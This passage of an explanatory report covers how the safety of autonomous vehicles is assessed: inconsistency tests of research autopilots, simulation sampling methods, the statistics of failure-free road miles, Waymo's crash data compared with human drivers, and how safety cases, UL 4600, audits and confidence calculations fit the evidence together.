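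| InterFuser | End-to-end | 1.7% of merges, 3.8% of lane changes |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | 4.2% of merges |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | 4.9% of merges |
| MILE | End-to-end | 7.3% of crossings with traffic lights |
| Autoware, Carla, LGSVL | Modular | None found |

The last row does not mean that those three drive well. LGSVL showed no inconsistency in the traffic-light tests because it failed them from every starting position. Most autopilots also often went first when the gap was too small. Transfuser did so in 71.5% of its tests at intersections with yield signs.

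The researchers found a more basic inconsistency in how the cars braked and accelerated. A car braking from 30 m/s passes through 27.5 m/s, so if it stops safely, a test that starts at 27.5 m/s with the same distance left should add nothing. But when Apollo started at 27.5 m/s, it needed 26.0 metres more to stop than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. Autoware needed 22.1 metres more. Seven of the eight autopilots were inconsistent in this way when braking, and all eight were when accelerating.

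In one case, the Carla autopilot started 11.05 metres from the meeting point at 5 m/s and crossed safely ahead of another vehicle. A second test started from a state the autopilot had passed through 2.7 metres into that run, with the other vehicle in the matching position. This time the autopilot accelerated less and crashed.

Some of this inconsistency may come from the tests. A controller that carries information from one moment to the next loses it when a tester starts the car mid-manoeuvre, which doesn't happen in ordinary driving. The autopilots were also research or open-source systems, and some tests used only two or four starting states, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis. The finding about rationality is less likely to be a product of the tests, because it comes from comparing complete tests that differ only in how much room the car has.

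Li and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees are impossible for current autopilots, and that developers should design for consistency from the start. They show how to do this for simple braking but find it hard to imagine for end-to-end systems. A more modest response would be to test a random sample of easier cases along with the hardest one. This would measure how often the system is inconsistent, but an assessor could no longer treat a pass on the hardest case as proof that the system would pass the easier ones.

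### Simulation and the search for rare failures

Simulation lets developers stage crashes without hurting anyone, repeat a test exactly and change one detail at a time. It also lets them focus on rare failures, which road testing mostly misses. Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, considers it infeasible to demonstrate a very low rate of severe collisions by brute force, even in simulation. It uses an in-house AI tool called BreakPoint in its safety testing.

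**Importance sampling** makes rare conditions common in the tests and then corrects for having done so. Suppose ice affects one trip in 10,000. A developer simulates 1,000 trips, half of them on ice, and the car crashes in 50 of the icy trips and none of the others. Since the tests included ice 5,000 times too often, each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash:

estimated crash rate = 50 × (1/5,000) / 1,000 = 1 in 100,000 trips

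Ordinary sampling would need about five million simulated trips to produce 50 crashes.

**Subset simulation** breaks a rare event into steps that are each more common. If one trip in 100 involves a close approach, one close approach in 100 becomes a near miss, and one near miss in 100 ends in a crash, then one trip in a million ends in a crash. Testers can estimate the probability of each step from a few thousand runs.

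Other methods search directly for failures, for example by combining features of two dangerous scenarios. They can find problems quickly, but the number they find is a poor measure of how often the car will crash. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 accidents generated by a tool called AV-Fuzzer, which found that other vehicles were to blame for 151. They also cite another tool, DoppelTest, which produced 52 accidents, of which only four were distinct. To interpret a crash count, an assessor needs to know whether the car could have avoided the crashes and how many distinct causes they had.

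Importance sampling gives a rate, but only if the developer knows how common the conditions are. If ice actually affects one trip in 1,000, the estimate above is ten times too low. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, are developing a way to estimate such frequencies from customers' cars. Software would summarise each drive as a series of manoeuvres, with equations for how speed and position change, so that cars could send compact descriptions instead of full recordings. When they wrote, they had not yet worked out how best to represent the connections between these quantities.

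The simulator also has to be realistic. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) identifies accurate sensor models as a central difficulty, because they are complex to build and need a lot of computing power. The problem is worse for end-to-end systems, which need artificial camera images that affect them as real ones would. Developers can test a separate planner with a list of objects and their positions.

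Running more simulations does not correct errors caused by an unrealistic simulator. Suppose a car fails once per ten million simulated miles, but on real roads a kind of camera glare that the simulator does not reproduce causes one additional failure per million miles. The true failure rate is then 11 times the simulated one. Another billion simulated miles would make the estimate of the simulated rate more precise, but it would still omit the failures caused by glare.

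Developers can check for such errors by running the same tests in the simulator and on a track, then comparing what the sensors detect and how the car moves. ISO 34502, a 2022 standard on scenario-based testing, has an annex on qualifying virtual test platforms, and some governments set their own rules. Good agreement in ordinary braking and lane changes is useful evidence, but it may not extend to a pedestrian stepping out through glare and spray. Developers most need the simulator for such events, but they have few real recordings to compare it with.

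## What failure-free road miles can show

Road tests don't depend on a simulator being realistic, because the glare, the spray and the other drivers are real. But serious crashes are rare, so even a dangerous car may drive a long way without one. Showing by testing that aircraft software meets its safety target would take over a hundred thousand years. The target for cars is less strict, and a large fleet can drive millions of miles a week, so we can answer some safety questions by road testing but not others.

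### How many miles a test needs

Suppose a car has a constant chance r of causing a death in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. For a confidence level C, a tester chooses n so that a car exactly at the limit would pass with a probability of only 1 − C:

e^(−rn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a car must drive −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

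This means that a car worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being as safe as a human driver.

The test is much shorter for commoner events, but much longer if the developer wants to measure the rate precisely or show that the car is better than human drivers:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
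|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than the human rate, if the car is truly 20% better | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Failures during the test also increase the mileage required. After one death, the car would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim that 275 million miles without a death would support. After two, it would need about 578 million.

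The last row of the table comes from a different formula:

n = r_car × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r_human − r_car))²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance that the test detects a real improvement. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a car that is 20% safer would cause about 99. Chance alone can easily move such a count by ten or so, which is why the test has to be this long. For a car that is 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test would need 215 billion miles.

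These mileage figures assume that the rate for human drivers is known exactly, although it changes from year to year and many injuries go unreported. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the required distance would fall from 275 million miles to 224 million.

### Constant risk, representative roads and fixed software

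The formula works only if every mile carries the same risk, the test roads resemble the roads customers will use, and the software stays the same. Suppose a car causes one death per billion miles in dry weather and one per 10 million in heavy rain. If 1% of the test miles are in heavy rain, the car causes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles overall and has a 58% chance of completing the 275 million miles without a death. If customers then drive 20% of their miles in heavy rain, the same car causes 2.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate.

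Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in US cities, drove a little under four million miles a week in the first half of 2026. If it updated its software every week, each version would drive less than 2% of the 275 million miles.

Zhao and colleagues suggest one reason to treat the risk as constant anyway. A simple safety subsystem without machine learning might prevent most accidents, so retraining the rest of the driving system would hardly change the accident rate. They consider this only a first approximation, because retraining also changes which mistakes the subsystem has to catch.

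### Adding what developers knew before the test

The mileage formula leaves out everything developers knew before the test, but Bayesian inference can include it. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But an assessor can rarely justify a complete prior. Choosing a convenient mathematical curve adds assumptions that nobody has defended, and these can determine the result when the test produces few or no failures.

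Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state only part of a prior belief. It then uses whichever prior consistent with that part gives the least confidence after the test. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the assessor starts out 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, meaning no more than 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The assessor doesn't specify how the other 10% of probability is distributed. The goal is to reach 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

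If the test produces no deaths, the least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at the goal, because that is the worst rate that still meets it. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate. This may seem generous, since the car could be far worse than that, but a far worse car would probably kill someone during the test. A car only slightly worse than a human driver is the hardest to detect. After 69 million miles without a death, the calculation is:

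| | Car that just meets the goal | Car slightly worse than human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance of no deaths in 69 million miles | 0.992 | 0.470 |
| Product | 0.893 | 0.047 |

confidence after the test = 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047) = 95%

The car therefore needs only a quarter of the 275 million miles. But the assessor was already 90% confident before the first mile, and the test only reduced the doubt from 10% to 5%. Changing the prior confidence in the same formula changes the mileage a great deal:

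| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 1% | 699 million |

A single death has an even larger effect. In the 90% case, it would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Zhao and colleagues assume that any car would cause at least one death per 10¹⁵ miles on average, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Once a death has occurred, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at that rate. A car that safe would almost never cause a death, so the death is strong evidence that the car belongs to the other 10%.

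The method also depends on what the developer recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to allow each planned movement. In their example, it raises two false alarms and misses two dangers in 50,000 decisions. A log that recorded only "four errors" would hide this difference. They found that assessors who try to use such coarse records cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

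### A rule of thumb for the next stretch of driving

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a simpler version. As with aircraft software, a failure-free run alone gives only a 50% chance that an equally long run will also be failure-free. If the assessor already had strong grounds to believe that the system has few or no critical faults, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely to be failure-free too.

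To see why, let θ be the prior confidence that the system never fails, and s the chance that a faulty system would survive the first n hours. To survive the next 10n as well, it has to get through 11 such periods:

chance of no failure in the next 10n hours = (θ + (1 − θ)s¹¹) / (θ + (1 − θ)s)

The least favourable value of s lies in the middle, because a very bad system would probably have failed already and a very good one will probably not fail later. With 95% prior confidence, the chance of no failure in the next 10n hours is at least 96%. That minimum falls to 60% with 50% prior confidence and to 16% with 10%.

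This suggests expanding in steps, which Strigini calls "bootstrapping" confidence in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*. With 90% prior confidence, after a period without mishaps, the chance of no mishaps over the next five times as much driving is about 94%. A company could run one car for a year, then five, and add more as the safe miles accumulate. Each step limits the harm to the public if the company is wrong, but the company never has to show that its cars will meet a strict target for their whole working lives.

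### Where prior confidence in a learned policy would come from

Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, what its hazards are and how developers have dealt with them. They write mainly about traditional systems, and nobody has that understanding of a learned driving policy. In the 90% example, the assessor must also believe, before any road testing, that the car will probably cause no more than one death in about nine billion miles.

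Simulation could supply some of that belief, to the extent that the simulator is realistic, but the record of similar systems is still short. The simple safety subsystems that Zhao and colleagues have in mind are the most promising source of it. But Strigini warns that a safety monitor is less likely to be perfect in a complex environment, partly because making it catch more dangers also makes it raise more false alarms. How much the monitor helps also depends on which dangerous situations the main system gets into. He concludes that the very strong prior claims needed to make up for limited testing are "not commonly believable as of now".

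For a learned policy without an independent safety subsystem, prior confidence of 10% seems easier to defend than 90%. At 10%, the conservative method requires more miles than Kalra and Paddock's formula, but it is still useful because a developer who claims to need only 69 million miles must state the prior belief behind that number.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published the largest comparison between a driverless fleet and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo did the analysis itself, using methods it had published in peer-reviewed journals. The counts below follow from its published rates. The intervals are approximate, because they treat the human benchmark as exact:

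| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The fleet had enough injury crashes for a clear result, and the difference from human drivers is large. An improvement of 20% would have been much harder to detect. The reduction also varies by type of crash:

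| Crashes with any reported injury | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. This does not mean that Waymo's cars have more of them. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains, a type of crash becomes a larger share of the total when its rate falls by less than average, which is what happened here. In many of these crashes, the other driver probably hit the Waymo. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, in an earlier and smaller set of crashes, driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human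 drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, so most of the reduction does not depend on it.

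Waymo's cars are also newer than most. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re therefore compared insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with claims for recent human-driven models. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, supports the general finding. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, a rate 68% lower than human drivers', and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher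 in Austin, where the sample was small.

The IIHS team had to judge from each report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in this measure may explain the weaker result in San Francisco. The analysis was independent, but most of the data came from Waymo, which supplied the mileage voluntarily and filed its own crash reports as federal rules require.

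Streetsblog USA also argues that the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. Koopman adds that companies have an incentive to choose a favourable baseline, and that a low average risk can hide negligent driving in particular situations or a shift of risk from one group to another.

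These criticisms do not overturn the main finding that, on surface streets in these five areas, Waymo's service has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. That finding covers the whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars in unusual situations, and combines all its software versions. It does not measure the safety of the learned policy alone or of the latest version.

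### Other designs and other cities

Waymo's record is no evidence that another company's system is safe, even if that company also uses neural networks. The other company needs its own mileage and crash counts. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but could not calculate crash rates because neither company had published its mileage.

Miles driven in one city are some evidence of how safe the same cars will be in another. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million death-free miles in one city, with the 90% prior confidence described earlier. If the assessor is 99% confident that the car will be no more dangerous in a second city, the car needs about 19 million more death-free miles there. If the assessor is only 80% confident, the car needs about 170 million, which is more than it drove in the first city. In the least favourable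 case, the first city is so safe that a clean record there is no evidence of safety in the second. The same calculation applies to new software.

Waymo's injury crash rate was 65% to 90% below the human benchmark in each of its five areas. That is a reason to expect good results in a similar American city, but much weaker evidence about freeways, which Waymo left out because it had driven few miles on them, or about snow, which its current cities rarely get.

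### Deaths

Waymo does not compare deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It counted three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. The 95% upper limit would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none were fatal, and 2.9 if all three were. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. The comparison is rough, because the human figures include freeways and country roads, and one crash can kill several people. Even with no fatal crashes, Waymo's mileage would be barely enough to suggest that it was no worse than the human average.

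The fall in injuries makes a fall in deaths likely but does not prove it. Human drivers have about 71 reported injuries for every death. If driverless cars cut injuries by 82% and left deaths unchanged, they would have about 13 injuries for every death. That would be surprising, because speeding and drunk driving are leading causes of fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars are designed not to speed and cannot be drunk. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But reconstructing human crashes cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

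Companies that test with a person at the wheel can also count how often that person takes over. Zhao and colleagues advise against measuring safety this way. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily or miss a danger that happens to cause no harm, and they may pay less attention as the car improves. A company could also improve its figure by discouraging its drivers from taking over.

Waymo may eventually drive enough miles to show that its death rate is below the 2013 human average. If its true rate is 80% lower, about 580 million miles would very probably be enough. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles. At the pace of the following six months, the fleet would reach 580 million in early 2028. The measured death rate would be an average over every version of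 the software since the service began.

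## How a safety case joins the evidence

Development records, scenario tests and road miles each support only part of the claim that a car is safe. In a safety case, developers have to explain in writing how this evidence fits together and why it is enough.

A standard such as DO-178B specifies what evidence is required, but not the argument connecting that evidence to safety. Rushby suggests that committee members presumably debate this argument when deciding what evidence to require, but don't usually record it. A system can then pass by satisfying the standard, even if the standard suits that system badly. Developers can tailor a safety case to a single product, which is useful for something as new as a learned driving policy, but they lose some of the collective experience that goes into a standard.

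### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car yields to pedestrians at crossings". Evidence is a record of what people observed or did. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the main claim.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) adds a "side claim", which states the conditions under which a step in the argument holds. If engineers argue that a car is safe because it handles each of 12 hazards, the side claim is that there are no other hazards.

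A defeater is a reason that a step in the argument might fail. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, for example because engineers ran the tests on an older version of the software. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video of the car driving past a waiting pedestrian. Developers can show that a defeater is mistaken, or they can change the car or the argument to deal with it. If the remaining risk is small enough, they can accept it and record why.

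### A small case for yielding at crossings

Suppose a developer claims that a car fails to yield at most once in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians at marked crossings, by day or night and in any weather. The developer supports this with three smaller claims and a side claim:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers tested the version that customers will use, on situations that were not in its training data | Version logs and data records | Somebody retrained the policy after the tests |
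| The car yields in every crossing situation on the developer's list | 50,000 simulated tests, all passed | Simulated rain does not affect the network as real rain does |
| The car yields on real roads | 30,000 recorded encounters with no failures | The log omits pedestrians whom the car never detected |
| Side claim: the tests and road data cover the crossings the car will meet | Hazard analysis and a comparison of the tests with road data | Only 600 of the road encounters happened on rainy nights |

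By the formula for failure-free miles, 30,000 encounters without a failure are just enough to support the target with 95% confidence. But if the car's own detections determine what counts as an encounter, a car that often failed to notice pedestrians would produce the same failure-free log. The developer could have people check the raw video instead. If they had time to check only 3,000 encounters and found no failures, the evidence would support a limit of one failure in 1,000 encounters.

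If they check all 30,000 and the log is accurate, the weakest part of the safety case is the evidence for rain at night. On their own, the 600 failure-free encounters in those conditions support an upper limit on the failure rate of only one in 200. The rest of the evidence comes from simulation, so it depends on whether simulated rain affects the network as real rain does, and nobody can check that by reading the network's weights.

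The developer could record more rainy nights, compare the simulator with the 600 real encounters, or exclude rainy nights from the operational design domain. Recording another 30,000 encounters in dry weather would lengthen the case without strengthening this link.

The example also shows how process and product evidence differ. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that good evidence must be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure they describe is:

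weight = (P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) / (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))

A car that fails once in 100,000 encounters has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, while a car that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 has about a 5% chance. If these are the two possibilities, the clean road record has a weight of 0.87, where 1 is the maximum. If teams with a safe policy pass an audit of their records 95% of the time, and teams with an unsafe policy pass 90% of the time, passing the audit has a weight of only 0.03.

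The developer still needs the records in order to show which version drove the 30,000 encounters. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on these probabilities. They think rating them "low", "medium" or "high" is enough to expose weak evidence.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is the main standard for writing such a case for a driverless vehicle. Koopman, its lead technical contributor, said "We're standardizing the safety case" in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Mobility Engineering's article about the first edition in 2020.

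Most of that edition's 281 pages are requirements, followed by lists of things for developers to consider. These range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre marks on a freshly paved black road. Each item has a grade, from mandatory to recommended, and developers can leave out items that don't matter for their vehicle. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case, and developers are expected to add to the lists. The case must also cover any infrastructure and support services that the vehicle's safety depends on.

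UL 4600 covers testing, data integrity and the qualification of tools, so the developer in the crossing example would have to address the quality of the road log and the simulator. But the standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, so the developer would still choose the target of one failure in 10,000. It also does not prescribe a design or any particular sensor. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) pairs UL 4600 with ISO 5083, a newer document on automated driving, because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 alone do not cover enough for highly automated cars.

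According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, experts on the development team assess the technical substance of the case, while an independent assessor mainly checks that it is complete and that its parts are traceable. The assessor can be an employee of the developer, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outsider. The assessor's report states how far the case meets the standard, but not what the case contains. The developer doesn't have to show the case to anyone outside the company.

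Two companies could therefore both conform to UL 4600 with very different cars and targets. Conformity is valuable evidence that a company has considered a long list of ways it could be wrong, but the public cannot tell from it how often the car fails to yield.

### Waymo's safety case

Waymo has published more about its method than about the case itself. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) "a methods paper, not a results paper". The case covers Waymo's whole ride-hailing service, including remote assistance and roadside help. It sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's equipment, its driving or the running of the service.

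For each of its testing methods, Waymo claims that the criterion for passing is reasonable and that the method provides credible evidence that the car meets it. Staff record the arguments in a table with links to the evidence. Two more columns list each argument's limitations and the alternatives the company considered, with its reasons for rejecting them.

One of Waymo's methods compares the car with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in dangerous situations caused by other road users. It shows how well the car responds to other people's mistakes, but not how often the car creates danger itself, so Waymo needs other methods for that.

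Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a new release. Several of them would apply to the crossing example:

- Engineers turn the traffic rules into requirements they can test. The car must reach minimum scores in groups of scenarios, and Waymo compares how often it complies with a target rate.
- Waymo tests whether the car avoids collisions with pedestrians as well as the model human driver does.
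- Reviewers examine notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, drawing on the results of all the other criteria.

The 2025 paper doesn't include the targets. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure, and then on minimum values. They also write that a fully quantitative total of the risks is "not currently achievable", so experts have to use judgement to combine the results. In a separate announcement, Waymo (2025) says the industry has not agreed on how companies should build the case for deployment.

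Outsiders can therefore see what kinds of test Waymo would use to check that its cars yield at crossings, but not how often it allows the cars to fail to yield. Its published crash rates are useful evidence about the service as a whole, but they cannot replace this allowed failure rate. A car could often fail to yield without hitting anyone, because most pedestrians would wait or step back.

### What outside auditors have examined

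TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has audited three Waymo programmes. Waymo (2024) describes a review of its work with emergency responders. Waymo (2025) announced audits of its remote assistance and safety case programmes.

For the safety case audit, TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's policies on writing claims, finding evidence and managing the process. It also interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. According to Waymo, the audit confirmed that the programme followed guidance from an industry consortium, the AVSC, and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. For the remote assistance audit, TÜV SÜD looked at training and working practices and spent several days watching operations.

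These are audits of procedure. In the crossing example, they could confirm that the developer has a process for setting the target of one failure in 10,000, that someone wrote down the objections, and that a reviewer signed the result. All of this could be true even if the car fails once in 500 encounters. To determine whether the car yields often enough, an assessor would have to decide whether the target was strict enough, examine the test results and the raw road data, and preferably rerun some of the tests.

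Favarò and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in the 2023 paper. They write that the quality of an argument does not establish whether the driving system is good or bad. An audit of procedure is still worthwhile, because evidence from a company that ignores its own rules would be hard to trust.

### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

A safety case is harder to build when passengers can tell the car what to do. Yu and colleagues developed a method for such cars and tried it on SimLingo, a research vision-language-action model. They began with a standard hazard analysis. They listed five functions, including interpreting camera images, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and worked out how each could fail. They considered these failures in nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and crossing an intersection. They then rated the resulting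 hazards and wrote safety goals for the most serious ones.

Ordinary hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong. Yu and colleagues added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a safe instruction. They need these because a car that refused every instruction would never obey a dangerous one, but its ability to take instructions would be useless.

The analysis produced two patterns, or argument templates with blanks for the details of a particular car. One covers refusing dangerous instructions, and the other covers accepting safe ones. Each pattern divides its claim by driving situation, and developers keep dividing until they can attach evidence to each of the smallest claims. The method has them look for this evidence in the system's own documentation.

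The study shows how to organise evidence about instructions, but it doesn't measure how often SimLingo refuses a dangerous one. Some of the claims are also too vague to fail a test. For example, one function is to process camera information "properly", with no error rate or distance specified.

The top claim, that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe to use", is explicitly limited to driving in the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Real pedestrians watch an approaching car and react to it, so even perfect results under these conditions would be limited evidence that SimLingo is safe at a real crossing.

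The nine driving situations are also broad categories. The instruction "keep going" is safe at an empty crossing but dangerous when a child steps out, so developers would need to test the same words in many scenes. Yu and colleagues plan to add patterns for ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions, and to study other driving models, in cities and on highways.

### Bias, omission and the Nimrod

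People who write a safety case usually want to show that the system is safe, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for contrary evidence. In a 2020 critique discussed by Favarò and colleagues, the system safety specialist Nancy Leveson argued that the usual tree of claims encourages this confirmation bias. Companies may also assemble the case after making their decisions and include only the favourable results.

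A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, crashed in 2006 even though the type had a safety case. Rushby notes that an independent review later found the case worthless. One bad case doesn't discredit the method, but it shows that an organisation can produce a safety case without getting the protection it is supposed to provide.

Waymo's columns for limitations and rejected alternatives are meant to counter confirmation bias. Certified safety experts who did not develop the testing methods write the case. The people who own those methods then check it, and a third reviewer looks for bias. All of them work for Waymo. Publishing the method makes it harder for the company to change its rules quietly, but Waymo still decides which results outsiders see.

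Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 makes the search for objections part of the case. Developers record each objection, or defeater, and how they dealt with it, much as safety engineers log hazards. They must ask whether their evidence would look the same if the claim were false. They should also try to make every step deductive, meaning that the main claim must be true if the smaller claims and the side claim are. Any gap in the reasoning then shows up as a side claim that needs evidence.

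A separate team can also write a "countercase", which argues that the system is unsafe. In the crossing example, that team would need only one strong defeater, such as the pedestrians missing from the log. This seems the most promising remedy because it gives the second team a reason to find evidence the first overlooked. It would work best if the second team had full access to the data and did not depend on the product's success.

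Before the finished case can be accepted, developers must have dealt with every objection they know about and be sure that no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. Nobody can list every situation in which a learned policy might behave badly, so the side claim that the developer has considered all the important ones will usually be the hardest to defend.

### Putting a number on confidence

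Engineers have no agreed way to calculate how confident decision-makers should be in a safety case's conclusion. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed methods and got implausible results from every one by altering the examples that came with them. In one example, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

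Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, see dangers both in using numbers and in avoiding them. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Officials interpreted the verbal estimate "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

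Their own earlier approach was to multiply the confidence in all the smaller claims. This gives very low results for long arguments: 20 claims at 95% each give only 36%. A more cautious version, which adds up the doubts, gives zero. They no longer recommend either for general use. In the 2025 method, the calculation depends on how the smaller claims relate to each other:

| Relationship between the claims | Calculation | Example |
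|---|---|---|
| Two independent methods check the same thing | Multiply the doubts | 5% × 10% = 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence |
| Each claim covers a different part of the risk | Average them, weighted by each part's share of the risk | 60% × 90% + 30% × 95% + 10% × 80% = 90.5% |
| Each claim depends on the ones before it | Multiply the confidence in each, given the ones before | 90% × 89% × 95% = 76.1% |

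The assessor then multiplies the result by the confidence in the side claim. In the first row, the side claim is that the two methods are different enough and sufficient together. With 90% confidence in that claim, the result falls from 99.5% to just under 90%.

In the crossing example, simulation and road data could both miss the same behaviour if engineers modelled the simulated pedestrians on the same road recordings. The two checks would then not be independent. In the worst case, the second method adds nothing and the confidence stays at 95%, the higher of the two figures.

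Bloomfield and Rushby avoid the strangest results by checking the logic first. An assessor who is only 0.01% confident that the hazard list is complete should reject the case without calculating anything. A claim with 70% confidence is harder to judge, because somebody has to decide whether that is high enough to count as true. Their latest revision (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) keeps this order, with logic and the search for defeaters as the main tests and probability as an additional one.

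Graydon and Holloway also show that developers can change a simple average by dividing the claims differently. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived because a smaller piece of evidence should usually justify less confidence. Weighting also solves the problem if the ten parts together have the same share of the risk as the original claim, but the assessor then has to estimate that share.

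Bloomfield and Rushby say these confidence figures are subjective judgements, preferably ones on which several assessors agree. Assessors estimate how far to trust each piece of evidence, whether two methods are independent, and how likely the list of hazards is to be complete. The calculation makes these opinions consistent and shows which ones affect the result most.

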